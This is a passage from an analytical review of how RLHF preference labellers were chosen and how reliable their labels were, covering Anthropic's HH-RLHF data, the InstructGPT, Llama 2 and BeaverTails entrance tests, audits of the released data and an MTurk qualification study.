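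The rule probably had less influence on the harmlessness labels. Workers outside the select group mostly received red-teaming tasks, in which they picked the more harmful of two answers. The conversation continued from the answer they picked, so it tended to get worse as it went on, while helpfulness conversations tended to get better. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully trick the model. They later concluded that it had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have workers choose the better answer. Writing well in a red-teaming task largely means provoking the model skilfully. Whether people who do this well are also good judges of harm is a separate question from whether people who ask interesting questions are good judges of help, but the conjecture does not distinguish the two.

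The writing check does not seem to have acted as a hidden degree requirement. In an anonymous survey, 20 of 28 select workers (71%) had a college or graduate degree, compared with 74 of 115 general workers (64%), a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Select workers were noticeably younger, with 46% under 35 compared with 25% of general workers.

### The 63% agreement rate

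Bai and colleagues checked label quality only afterwards. On about 320 comparisons from their test data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. OpenAI's researchers and summary labellers had agreed on 73% to 77% of comparisons.

With 320 comparisons, the figure has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. The researchers also suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on these comparisons than on the full test set. More close calls or careless labels than usual would reduce the model's accuracy, and would also lower the researchers' agreement with the crowdworkers.

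The crowdworkers also had an advantage over anyone who labelled the same pair later, because they knew what they had meant by their question. If a worker asks for something to do at the weekend, and one answer proposes shopping and the other the zoo, the worker knows which is more useful, while a researcher has to guess. Some of the 37% disagreement may therefore be due to the researchers lacking this information.

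Similar agreement rates are not unusual for open-ended material. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing the quality of model outputs, an annotator's pick matched the majority of the other annotators in 66.2% of cases (95% interval 61.8% to 70.7%). Matching a majority should be somewhat easier than matching one other person, so the two figures are closer than they look.

### How a reward model can agree better than its labellers

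Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. This is probably because a reward model fits one scoring rule to tens of thousands of labels, so the workers' unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out and only their shared tendencies remain.

Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the researchers pick the better answer 84% of the time, which is what the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers would imply if they were equally good judges. The earlier relation between agreement and accuracy then gives the crowdworkers' accuracy *q*:

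2 × 0.63 − 1 = (2 × 0.84 − 1)(2*q* − 1)

This gives *q* ≈ 0.69. If five such workers voted on one pair and made independent errors, the majority would be right 82% of the time. The reward model is never trained on five votes for one pair, but it is trained on many similar pairs, which has a similar effect. The 84% comes from different researchers judging different material, so 0.69 is an illustration, not an estimate of how good Anthropic's workers were.

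Averaging cannot fully explain this, though. Bai and colleagues also found that the reward model agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the researchers. Suppose the model agreed with the researchers 65% of the time (the paper says only "slightly more"). Under the same assumptions, the model would be right 72% of the time, and if its errors were unrelated to the workers' errors, it would agree with them on only 58% of comparisons. But the model agreed with the workers more than any other pairing of the three groups agreed, so either the workers must be better judges than the researchers, or the model must have picked up habits that the workers share. The second is to be expected, because training rewards the model for predicting the workers' choices. Those habits may include both good taste and mistakes.

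The model's small lead over the crowdworkers may also be due to chance. If the model and the crowdworkers chose differently on 30% of the 320 comparisons, the difference between their agreement rates with the researchers would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) offers some independent support for averaging. It trained language models on Anthropic's prompts using either the human labels or feedback from a very small language model, with only 125 million parameters. Training on the small model's feedback could produce better results than training on the human labels, as we would expect if the small model had learned the general tendency of human preferences without the individual errors. However, other models judged the outputs, and they may favour the same kinds of output as the small model.

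### Writing well and judging well

A well-known psychology paper, Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), argues that the skills that make someone competent in a domain are often the ones needed to evaluate competence in it, whether their own or someone else's. It gives the example of grammar, where the knowledge needed to write a grammatical sentence is also the knowledge needed to recognise one.

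Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Several weeks later they brought back 17 of the weakest and 19 of the strongest students and asked each to mark five classmates' tests. The strong students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the weak students' marks at 0.37.

This supports the writing conjecture less than it seems to, because the grammar test involved no writing. Students decided whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The study therefore related one kind of judging to another, and it is unsurprising that people who do not know the right answers mark others' answers badly. Comparing only the top and bottom quarters of the class also shows a larger difference than one would find between two typical students.

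A second experiment comes closer to showing that skill causes good judgement. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems and then gave half of them a short lesson in solving them. Among the lowest scorers, those who had the lesson correctly judged whether their answer was right on 9.3 of the ten problems on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. For a labelling project, this result favours teaching labellers the subject at least as much as it favours choosing good writers.

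The skill also has to be relevant to the answer being judged. Someone who knows tenancy law is well placed to judge an answer about a withheld deposit, whether or not they write well. Writing skill should help a labeller judge clarity, tone and whether an answer did what the user asked, but it is less obvious how it would help them notice an invented statute.

Kruger and Dunning exempt domains where performance depends on more than knowledge. Basketball coaches can understand the game without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy they could not produce. If writing is partly like this, screening labellers by writing skill would reject some good judges. It could also admit fluent writers who know little about what they are judging.

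Kruger and Dunning also tested humour, which resembles preference labelling more closely than grammar does. They scored 65 students on how well their ratings of 30 jokes matched those of professional comedians. Eight comedians replied, and the researchers dropped the one whose ratings did not correlate with the others'. A labelling project does much the same when it scores labellers by agreement with its researchers and leaves out a dissenting expert. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that people might reasonably disagree about what is funny, which was one reason they turned to logic, where the questions had definite answers.

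Wikipedia's article *Dunning–Kruger effect* notes that mathematical analyses and comparisons across cultures have challenged the effect or its original explanation, and the University of Michigan's *why we think we know more than we do* says the concept is still debated. One mathematical objection, which Kruger and Dunning anticipated, is regression to the mean. Because self-ratings correlate only loosely with test scores, people picked for very low scores will on average rate themselves higher than they scored. They replied that regression could not explain why a logic lesson changed people's self-ratings.

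That dispute is about how people rate themselves. The writing conjecture would depend only on the finding about marking others' work, which regression in self-ratings does not affect. But this finding comes from 36 students at one university, and the difference was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Successes and failures of the trained model

The best evidence for Anthropic's crowdworkers is the reward model's score on a test the workers had no part in. The test, the HHH evaluation, is a set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had written in earlier work. The reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, whereas Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same set. Bai and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the model learned what they wanted from the crowdworkers'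 data.

A score of 86% is compatible with 63% agreement on individual labels. Averaging accounts for part of the gap, since a majority of three people who are each right 75% of the time would be right 84% of the time. The items also differ, because people wrote the HHH comparisons to illustrate a better and a worse answer, while the 320 comparisons came from real conversations, where both answers may be about equally good or bad.

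The score is weak evidence for the conjecture. It suggests that the labels, taken together, pointed in the direction the researchers wanted. It does not show that choosing good writers helped, because Bai and colleagues did not train a second reward model on labels from workers chosen some other way. Part of the 86% may also come from preference model pretraining, a stage the model went through before it was trained on any of the crowdworkers' labels.

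The reward model was confidently wrong on three comparisons in the HHH evaluation. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, sophisticated and misleading. The worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer claimed to have looked the matter up, then gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward model scored this answer far above one that apologised for not knowing.

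Selecting labellers for their prose might make this failure more likely, if good writers are more easily impressed by good writing. The election example is consistent with this but does not establish it. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on model-written text, so the failure may have come from a lack of training on carefully made human fakes.

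The workers' preference for answers with dead links is harder to excuse. The expanded instructions for the helpfulness task told them to check specific claims, never to reward the assistant for a falsehood, and to distrust all web links because the assistant often invented them. A worker who read this and still preferred an answer with a made-up link made an error, in Harvey and colleagues' terms, and the instructions were not ambiguous. Some workers may not have read the advice, since it was on a separate page linked from the task.

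The workers' falling for dead links counts only partly against the conjecture that good writers judge better than other workers, which could be true even if good writers judge badly. Refuting it would take evidence that weaker writers fell for dead links no more often than good writers did. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* finds that human preference scores in general under-represent factual accuracy, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic's workers.

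In the same project, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the trained model to the writers about 57% of the time. This result is also hard to interpret, because either the model had become very good or the crowdworkers liked the style it had learned from crowdworkers. The paper urges caution about this comparison.

### Audits of the released data

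In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), outside researchers Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, with the choices of eight reward models that did well on a public benchmark. They sorted the pairs of responses by how many of the eight models agreed with the human label.

| Reward models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
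|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues' main finding was that more than a quarter of the labels agreed with at most three of the eight models. The models can be wrong, so the researchers also had people check a sample. Three annotators each judged 160 comparisons, spread evenly over the four groups, and explained their choices. Unlike Anthropic's workers, they could answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

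In the group where no reward model agreed with the label, the researchers examined the cases in which their annotators also voted against it, and attributed 64% of them to plain mistakes by the original worker. One label in this group favours telling a user who wants a Christmas present for a dog to ask the dog, over suggesting a bed and some toys, possibly because the worker found it funny. This group makes up only 7% of the data, so such mistakes account for at most about 4.5% of all labels. The 64% is also based on at most 40 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 15 points or more either way.

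When the three annotators disagreed, it was mainly because they had different thresholds for how much a flaw matters (37%), had different ideas of what makes an answer good (29%) or were judging questions that depend on personal taste (28%). Mistakes accounted for 2%. Their Fleiss' kappa ranged from just over 0.2 to just over 0.4 across the groups. Anthropic's kappa of 0.26 between researchers and crowdworkers falls inside that range, although the question formats differ. Even careful people who have to explain their judgements do not agree much on this material, so selecting better workers could have raised agreement only by a limited amount.

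The harmlessness data fared worst in the audits. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations labelled the more harmless of a pair, a random tenth of those in the portion of the dataset they studied. In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

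A worker who identifies the less harmful of two harmful answers has labelled the pair correctly, so the 43.7% is not a rate of bad judgement. In the red-teaming task, workers clicked on the more harmful answer, and the other entered the dataset as the preferred response whatever its quality. The conversation then continued from the more harmful answer, so later turns often started from harmful text. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice, and say that they did not challenge the workers' own interpretation of harmlessness.

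They blame Anthropic's decision to leave harm undefined. Some workers tried to get the model to discuss bestiality or violent crime, while others asked what words one might spell with alphabet soup, and the dataset gives all of these equal weight. The workers' choice of topics also meant that the terms "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness prompts. Models trained on the data were excessively cautious to different degrees for different demographic groups. These problems come from what the workers chose to write, which Anthropic's selection rule examined, and not from how well they judged the answers.

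Anthropic's format partly allowed for pairs of poor answers. The expanded instructions told helpfulness workers to choose one of the middle buttons when two answers were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences. Yeh and colleagues still found many pairs in which both answers were bad, mostly in the harmlessness data, and recommend an explicit option for them. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) also reports pairs with two identical responses or an empty one, which no labeller could have judged sensibly.

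Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data. They reversed labels that matched no reward model's prediction, removed harmlessness pairs whose labels matched only one to three, and kept the rest, including disagreements of taste. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data in 77% of cases. It also predicted preferences more accurately, at 83% against 72%, but the two models were tested on their own versions of the data, and the cleaned test is easier because cleaning removes or reverses awkward pairs.

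The audits cannot test the writing-skill conjecture. Each record in the public preference files contains a preferred and a rejected conversation but does not identify the worker, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the better writers made fewer of the mistakes the audits found.

### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores labellers on writing and then measures their judgement of model answers. The closest evidence is a short passage in the appendix to Bai and colleagues' paper. Once they had workers reviewing each other's conversations, they considered using a worker's performance as a reviewer to estimate their quality as an author. If good writers tend to be good judges, as the conjecture holds, good judges should also tend to be good writers. But when the researchers compared the reviewing scores with their own spot-checks of the conversations,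 they "found poor agreement".

This is weak evidence against the conjecture, though it comes from the researchers who proposed it. It is weak because the paper gives no figures and the researchers thought their reviewing scores were noisy. Anthropic had also already recruited these workers through a platform qualification, and perhaps screened them by their dialogues, so range restriction could have obscured a real link between writing and judgement.

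The 63% agreement rate has the same limitation. It is a single average over the workers Anthropic used, with no writing scores and no figure for the workers it turned away. It may be low because writing is a poor guide to judgement, because the material was hard, or because the workers knew things the researchers did not. Without the writing check, it might have been 55% or 70%.

Anthropic had enough workers to test whether writing skill predicts labelling accuracy. Its survey reached 143 people across the select and general groups. Having each of them label the same 100 pairs with gold labels would have taken 14,300 labels, compared with the roughly 162,000 comparisons that the project collected. With 143 people, a correlation of 0.3 between writing and accuracy would have had a standard error of about 0.08, making it clearly distinguishable from zero. Giving everyone the same pairs would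 also have kept workers who held more ambitious conversations from looking like worse judges.

Studies of other labeller traits give little reason to expect writing skill to have a strong effect. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether crowdworkers' political knowledge, news reading, education or attention predicted how well their labels of texts matched a human reference. The preregistered hypothesis was that they would, but the study found little evidence of this. The paper concludes that label quality depends more on the text and the labelling rule than on the person. However, its sample was modest and it did not measure writing skill.

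Annotators' behaviour while labelling may be more informative. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements to see which parts of a prompt and two answers each annotator was reading. Annotators reread an answer in about half of trials. Agreement was higher where people reread and lower where they spent a long time reading. A long reading time may mean the pair was difficult, so a project that dropped its slowest readers could repeat the mistake of penalising people for being given hard material.

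A trial task is the obvious alternative to judging people by their writing. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) added short visual and auditory tests with objectively correct answers to a tool for labelling emotion, and gave them to ten experts and ten crowdworkers. The tests predicted with 80% accuracy which people would label reliably. If that means 16 people out of 20, the true rate could be between about 56% and 94%. Reliable labels may also be incorrect.

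## Entrance tests for InstructGPT, Llama 2 and BeaverTails

Anthropic assessed its crowdworkers after they had started work, by reading their conversations. OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that preceded ChatGPT, as did Meta for its chat model Llama 2 and researchers at Peking University for BeaverTails, a public dataset of judgements about harmful answers. All three published their pass marks. Most parts of the tests measured whether a candidate gave the same answers as the developer's own staff, so a pass shows that someone can reproduce those answers, but not that the answers were good.

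### OpenAI's test for InstructGPT

OpenAI's earlier labellers had compared summaries. For InstructGPT, they had to judge answers to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, some of it controversial. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they looked for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. They drew candidates from Upwork and Scale AI and ended up with about 40 labellers. The test had four parts:

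- Candidates flagged prompts and answers as sensitive or not. Sensitive meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content. The researchers had flagged the same material, and the score was the rate of agreement with them.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same customer prompt by overall quality. The score was again agreement with the researchers.
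- Candidates wrote their own answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise offence in many areas, but it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, it used the question about groups to ask people what offence they thought they could recognise.

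The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Nobody could score the self-assessment objectively, so the researchers made the final choice by their own judgement, using anonymised results.

A 75% cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing the test material. If half the items in the flagging test were sensitive, 75% agreement is a kappa of 0.5. If only a fifth were, a candidate who flagged nothing would score 80% and pass. Ouyang and colleagues say only that some of the items were sensitive. For rankings, the cutoff is slightly above the 73% rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about summaries in 2020. If the test material was as difficult as those summaries, a typical researcher marked against a colleague's answers would have narrowly failed.

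The test also selected labellers largely for noticing sensitive content, a skill that the training labels made little use of. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. Early in the project, labellers also rated whether each output was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violence.

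OpenAI set no degree requirement, but 17 of the 19 labellers who answered a survey had a degree. Filipino and Bangladeshi labellers each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. Nobody described themselves as Middle Eastern or Indigenous. Only 19 of the team's 40 labellers replied, which is too few to show much about how well the self-assessment widened the team's coverage.

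### Labellers who never took the test

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a group of labellers, from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, to find out whether the model would please people who had not helped train it. The result also allows a comparison between tested and untested labellers, which few projects offer.

Labellers who had passed the test agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% for untested labellers. These rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55, though the conversion is approximate because labellers could also rank two outputs as tied. The 4.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is about 2 points if the margins are standard errors, or about 1 point if they are 95% intervals, which the paper uses in its charts.

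Screening did not necessarily make the labellers worse, because the two groups probably judged different outputs. Ouyang and colleagues do not report that the outputs were the same. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of similar models, which are hard to tell apart. The untested group produced no training data, so its labels presumably came from evaluations that compared strong models with weak ones. In OpenAI's 2020 project, agreement varied greatly with the difficulty of the comparison, even among the researchers. The instructions also differed between training and evaluation.

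OpenAI may also have deliberately lowered agreement through its screening. It looked for a team sensitive to different kinds of offence, and such a team should disagree more about sensitive answers than one whose members share the same blind spots.

The comparison does show that the untested labellers were not careless, because they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, at about the same rate as the tested labellers. For the largest models, the tested labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. If the untested group had been half as attentive, in Cai and Li's sense, they would have preferred it only about 68% of the time. So the vendors could supply attentive labellers without OpenAI's test, and any benefit of the test must lie elsewhere, most likely in detecting sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures on that for either group, and they don't report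 how often either group agreed with the researchers once at work.

A second experiment divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the held-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups they were trained on. This small difference of 2.8 points is a rough measure of how much a reward model learns the preferences of its particular labellers. But these were OpenAI's regular labellers, nearly all of whom had presumably passed the test. The experiment therefore shows that one group of successful candidates could replace another with little effect on the reward model, but not what effect the rejected candidates would have had.

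### Meta's four tests for Llama 2

Meta's tests were longer, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes them in more detail. Candidates first took a timed 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two.

Candidates then answered 42 questions, in which they made judgements about sensitive topics, ranked answers and wrote two answers of their own. To pass, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In a further 31 questions, they graded answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. Meta had already collected its own team members' responses, and candidates had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 questions (87%). Finally, candidates responded to at least 6 prompts of their choice from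 a set of 18. Meta's staff checked whether the responses were good enough to use, and candidates needed an average score above 4 to pass.

A 31-question test cannot separate candidates very finely. Suppose a candidate has the same chance of matching the team on every question. Someone who would match the team 80% of the time in the long run then has a 23% chance of reaching the pass mark of 27, and someone who would match it 90% of the time has a 19% chance of missing it. The paper also doesn't report how often team members agreed with each other. If two of them typically differed on five or six of the 31 questions, candidates had to agree with the team more often than its own members agreed with each other.

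It is not certain that the people who compared answers took these tests. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documentation, connects all four with supervised fine-tuning, the earlier training stage in which a model learns from answers that people write. Chalkidis concludes that we do not know whether the tests applied to preference labellers. This view has some support, because the neighbouring passages on instructions and quality checks are mostly about written answers. But Touvron and colleagues present the tests as a way to choose people for "our different data collection tasks", and two of the tests include ranking answers, which people hired only to write would not need to do. It seems more likely than not that at least some preference labellers took them.

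There is also little evidence on how the successful candidates performed. Touvron and colleagues collected over 1.4 million comparisons but don't publish an agreement rate, noting only that labellers agreed more often when the two answers clearly differed. The accuracy of the reward models is indirect evidence. Meta's helpfulness model predicted the label on 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons and on 72.0% of Anthropic's, even though Anthropic had screened its workers far less.

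These figures don't fairly compare the two ways of choosing people, because Anthropic threw out the weakest preferences, whereas Meta kept comparisons that labellers had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Meta's model predicted the labellers' choice correctly 54.7% of the time on those comparisons, and 80.7% of the time when labellers had marked one answer as significantly better. Even so, the figures show that strict entrance tests, if the preference labellers took them, did not by themselves make labels easy to predict.

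Meta's labellers also marked whether each answer was safe, and Touvron and colleagues left out every comparison in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. They reasoned that people would prefer the safer answer. The excluded preferences had no effect on the model, whether or not they were right.

### Training to 90% agreement in BeaverTails

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected labels on answers to provocative questions, most of which came from Anthropic's red-teaming work. They hired through AIJet Data, a labelling company, and paid above the market rate so that they could be selective. All candidates had passed the College English Test, a Chinese university exam, and had to score at least 90% on a test marked against the research team's answers. Of about 200 candidates, 70 passed.

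The researchers rejected every batch of labels for the first two weeks. In one sitting, labellers judged whether a question and its answer were harmful, then ranked several answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. They disagreed with the researchers about whether a factual error makes an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or the legalisation of marijuana.

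They then split the task in two. In the first stage, labellers checked each answer, read together with the question, for 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. An answer counted as safe if it posed no risk in any category. In the second stage, labellers saw the safety labels and ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer explaining how to make an illegal drug could rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. Ji and colleagues credit the change with an increase of about 15% in agreement in their quality checks.

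AIJet's own reviewers inspected each batch. The researchers then sampled at least a tenth of it and accepted the batch only if agreement reached the contractual threshold of 90%. They did not aim for 100%, partly because they thought that would add more of their own biases to the data. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

Every labeller had matched the researchers on at least 90% of the entrance test, yet agreement on the real work started at 60% to 70%. The test presumably contained clearer or narrower questions than the job did. A high score did not predict agreement on the work until the researchers changed the task. Ji and colleagues do not report replacing any labellers in the meantime, so the improvement probably came from the new task, the almost daily discussion of labellers' questions and the pressure of rejected batches.

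### Judging harm or predicting the checkers

The labellers may have reached 90% agreement by becoming better judges of harm, or by becoming better at guessing what the researchers would accept. The researchers' answers served as the key for the entrance test, the standard for training and the condition for accepting a batch, so scores on all three would improve in the same way under either explanation.

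Some of the rules are hard to work out just by thinking about harm. The guidelines count an answer as safe if it wrongly claims that Ukraine elected its president on 6 January 2021, because the error has no bearing on safety, law or morality. They count strong subjective opinions on politics as unsafe. A labeller who gets these right has learned the project's definition of safety, which is a reasonable thing for a project to want.

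The definition can also be wrong. In another example, someone asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt, and the assistant says yes, if they control their other intake. The guidelines mark this as unsafe and call it an error of scientific common sense. The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 5 grams of salt a day, so the answer is defensible unless the guidelines meant sodium. A labeller who marked the answer safe for this reason would have lost a point for agreement.

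The second release of the dataset has more than three labels per answer on average, so readers can check the 90% figure against how often the labellers agreed.

| Judgement | Agreement between labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is more helpful | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is more harmless | 60.91% | 0.22 |

(The kappas are calculated from the agreement rates, using the 55% share of unsafe labels for the first row and a chance level of one half for the others.)

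If two labellers each match the same researcher on 90% of binary judgements and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. Labellers agreed on the safety label at almost exactly this rate, as they would if they had learned one rule and made scattered mistakes in applying it.

The labellers' agreement on the rankings, about 61% and 62%, is too low for each of them to have matched the same set of answers about 90% of the time. Two people who did so would differ on at most 20% of items, and so agree on at least 80%. The 88% to 92% may refer mainly to the safety labels, or the researchers may have approved rankings that they would not have produced themselves, which is easy to do when the labeller's answer is already on the screen. The researchers may also have disagreed with each other. Ji and colleagues do not break the figure down.

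Labellers had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, which should have settled some of the harmlessness pairs automatically, so agreement on the rest was presumably below 61%. These labellers had a degree, had passed an English exam and a 90% entrance test, and had been supervised for months, yet they agreed on which answer was more helpful about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its lightly vetted crowdworkers.

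Ji and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to comparing the two sets of people. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 judge how often each version beat the original.

| Training labels | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public data | 64.93% | 66.21% |
| BeaverTails team, one combined ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| BeaverTails team, separate rankings | 85.57% | 82.57% |

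The first two versions used the same kind of training and a single preference per pair, and they did about equally well. Labellers who had passed a 90% test gave no visible advantage over workers whom Anthropic had chosen by reading their chats. Separating the two questions made a large difference. The comparison is loose, since the two datasets contain different prompts and answers, and the third version also used a training method that maximises helpfulness within a limit on harm. GPT-4 judged the results using a prompt that listed the project's own 14 categories. Still, both the results and the rise in agreement suggest that what the labellers had to decide mattered more than how the project had chosen them.

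A better test of whether the labellers could judge harm would compare their judgements with those of doctors on medical answers and lawyers on legal ones, using subjects the guidelines don't cover. Some of the 130 or so people the project turned away would take the same test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers came from similar cultural backgrounds and may represent a narrow range of preferences.

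### Writing, agreement and self-report

Side by side, the three entrance tests look like this:

| What the test measured | InstructGPT | Llama 2 | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language ability | None | 90% on the first part of the language test, then an average of 4 on the rest | College English Test |
| Writing answers, rated by the developer | Average of 6 out of 7 on sensitive prompts | 4 out of 5 on two answers, then an average above 4 on six or more | None |
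| Agreement with the developer | 75% on flagging and 75% on rankings | 80% of 42 questions, then at least 27 of 31 | 90% |
| Self-report | Topics and groups the candidate feels able to judge | None | None |

The written answers are partly agreement tests, because the developers' staff graded them. A good answer would have scored badly if OpenAI's researchers found it too blunt or too cautious. Among the language tests, the College English Test and the grammar questions come closest to having answers set by someone other than the developer, but they are the weakest evidence of whether a person can recognise a harmful or unhelpful reply.

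OpenAI had a reason to test writing whether or not Anthropic's conjecture about writers and judges was right. Its labellers also wrote example answers for the model to learn from, so the test sampled part of the job. The same was true for anyone Meta hired to write. But Meta came to need that skill less during the project. Touvron and colleagues compared 180 human-written answers with their model's and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good, so they decided to put more of their labelling effort into comparisons. From then on, Meta needed people who could tell which of two competent answers was better, and only the ranking questions in its tests measured that ability.

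Agreement is the most direct of these measures if the developer wants to reproduce its own judgement at scale, though that goal has its own difficulties. Self-report is the weakest measure. Kruger and Dunning found that the weakest performers overrate themselves, so candidates' claims are worth checking. OpenAI could have given candidates material about the groups they had named and compared their flags with those of people from the groups, but Ouyang and colleagues describe no such check.

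None of the three projects reports whether candidates' scores predicted the quality of their later work. OpenAI had four scores for each labeller and Meta several more, and both later collected large numbers of labels from the same people. Correlating the scores with the quality of those labels would have shown which parts of the test predicted good labelling, at least among those who passed.

### What developers disclose now

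Most of what outsiders know about entrance tests comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis checked the public documentation for six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) against ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers. The survey covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

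It found no further information on selection from OpenAI after InstructGPT, or from Meta after Llama 2. The documentation for Gemma and Qwen had none. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but does not make clear whether these included preference labels.

Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 in 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025 briefly state that data work platforms engage and manage the people who work on its projects. They list the workers' tasks, including choosing preferred outputs, but give no criteria for selecting the workers, so an outsider could not tell from this whether Anthropic still looked for good writers.

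Chalkidis attributes the thinner record mainly to a change in what developers publish. Early papers followed academic conventions, while later technical reports and system cards concentrate on benchmark results and new capabilities. Developers also now rely more on labels and examples produced by models. Meta says that models generated most of the data for Llama 3's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Choosing human labellers may therefore matter less, though Anthropic's 2025 statement shows that people were still comparing answers.

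A developer that buys labels from a vendor without agreeing how the labellers will be selected may not know how they were chosen. Ji and colleagues did not deal with their labellers directly, and could describe the selection only because they had agreed its terms with AIJet. Without such terms, the choice of vendor becomes a selection criterion, and apparently an important one. Touvron and colleagues observed that different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, but they did not name the vendors or say what the better ones had done.

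## Qualification tests tried on 200 Mechanical Turk workers

The InstructGPT, Llama 2 and BeaverTails projects used entrance tests to choose labellers but published little about how well the tests worked. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) studied the selection process itself in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They put 200 MTurk workers through a two-stage test to find people to judge machine-written summaries, and recorded how many passed, what this cost and how well the successful workers agreed. They then gave the same work to people who had not taken the test, and some of it to experts.

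### From 200 workers to 12

All 200 workers lived in the United States, had more than 1,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. The approval rate is the share of a worker's finished tasks that the people who posted them approved rather than rejected.

The qualification task paid $1 and taught workers to judge a summary on six qualities, including grammar, faithfulness to the article and saliency, which means covering the most important information and leaving out the rest. Workers restated the instructions in their own words, then answered yes or no on each quality for three summaries. The third summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' answers with their own and called workers GOLD if they made no mistakes and SILVER if they made one.

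The GOLD and SILVER workers could go on to an endurance task, which paid $7.50 for about an hour's work. Each of its ten batches had an article and four summaries to rate for saliency from 1 to 10.

| Stage | Workers left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Met the platform requirements | 200 | |
| Passed the attention check | 138 | 62 failed it |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 (8 GOLD, 18 SILVER) | 112 made two or more |
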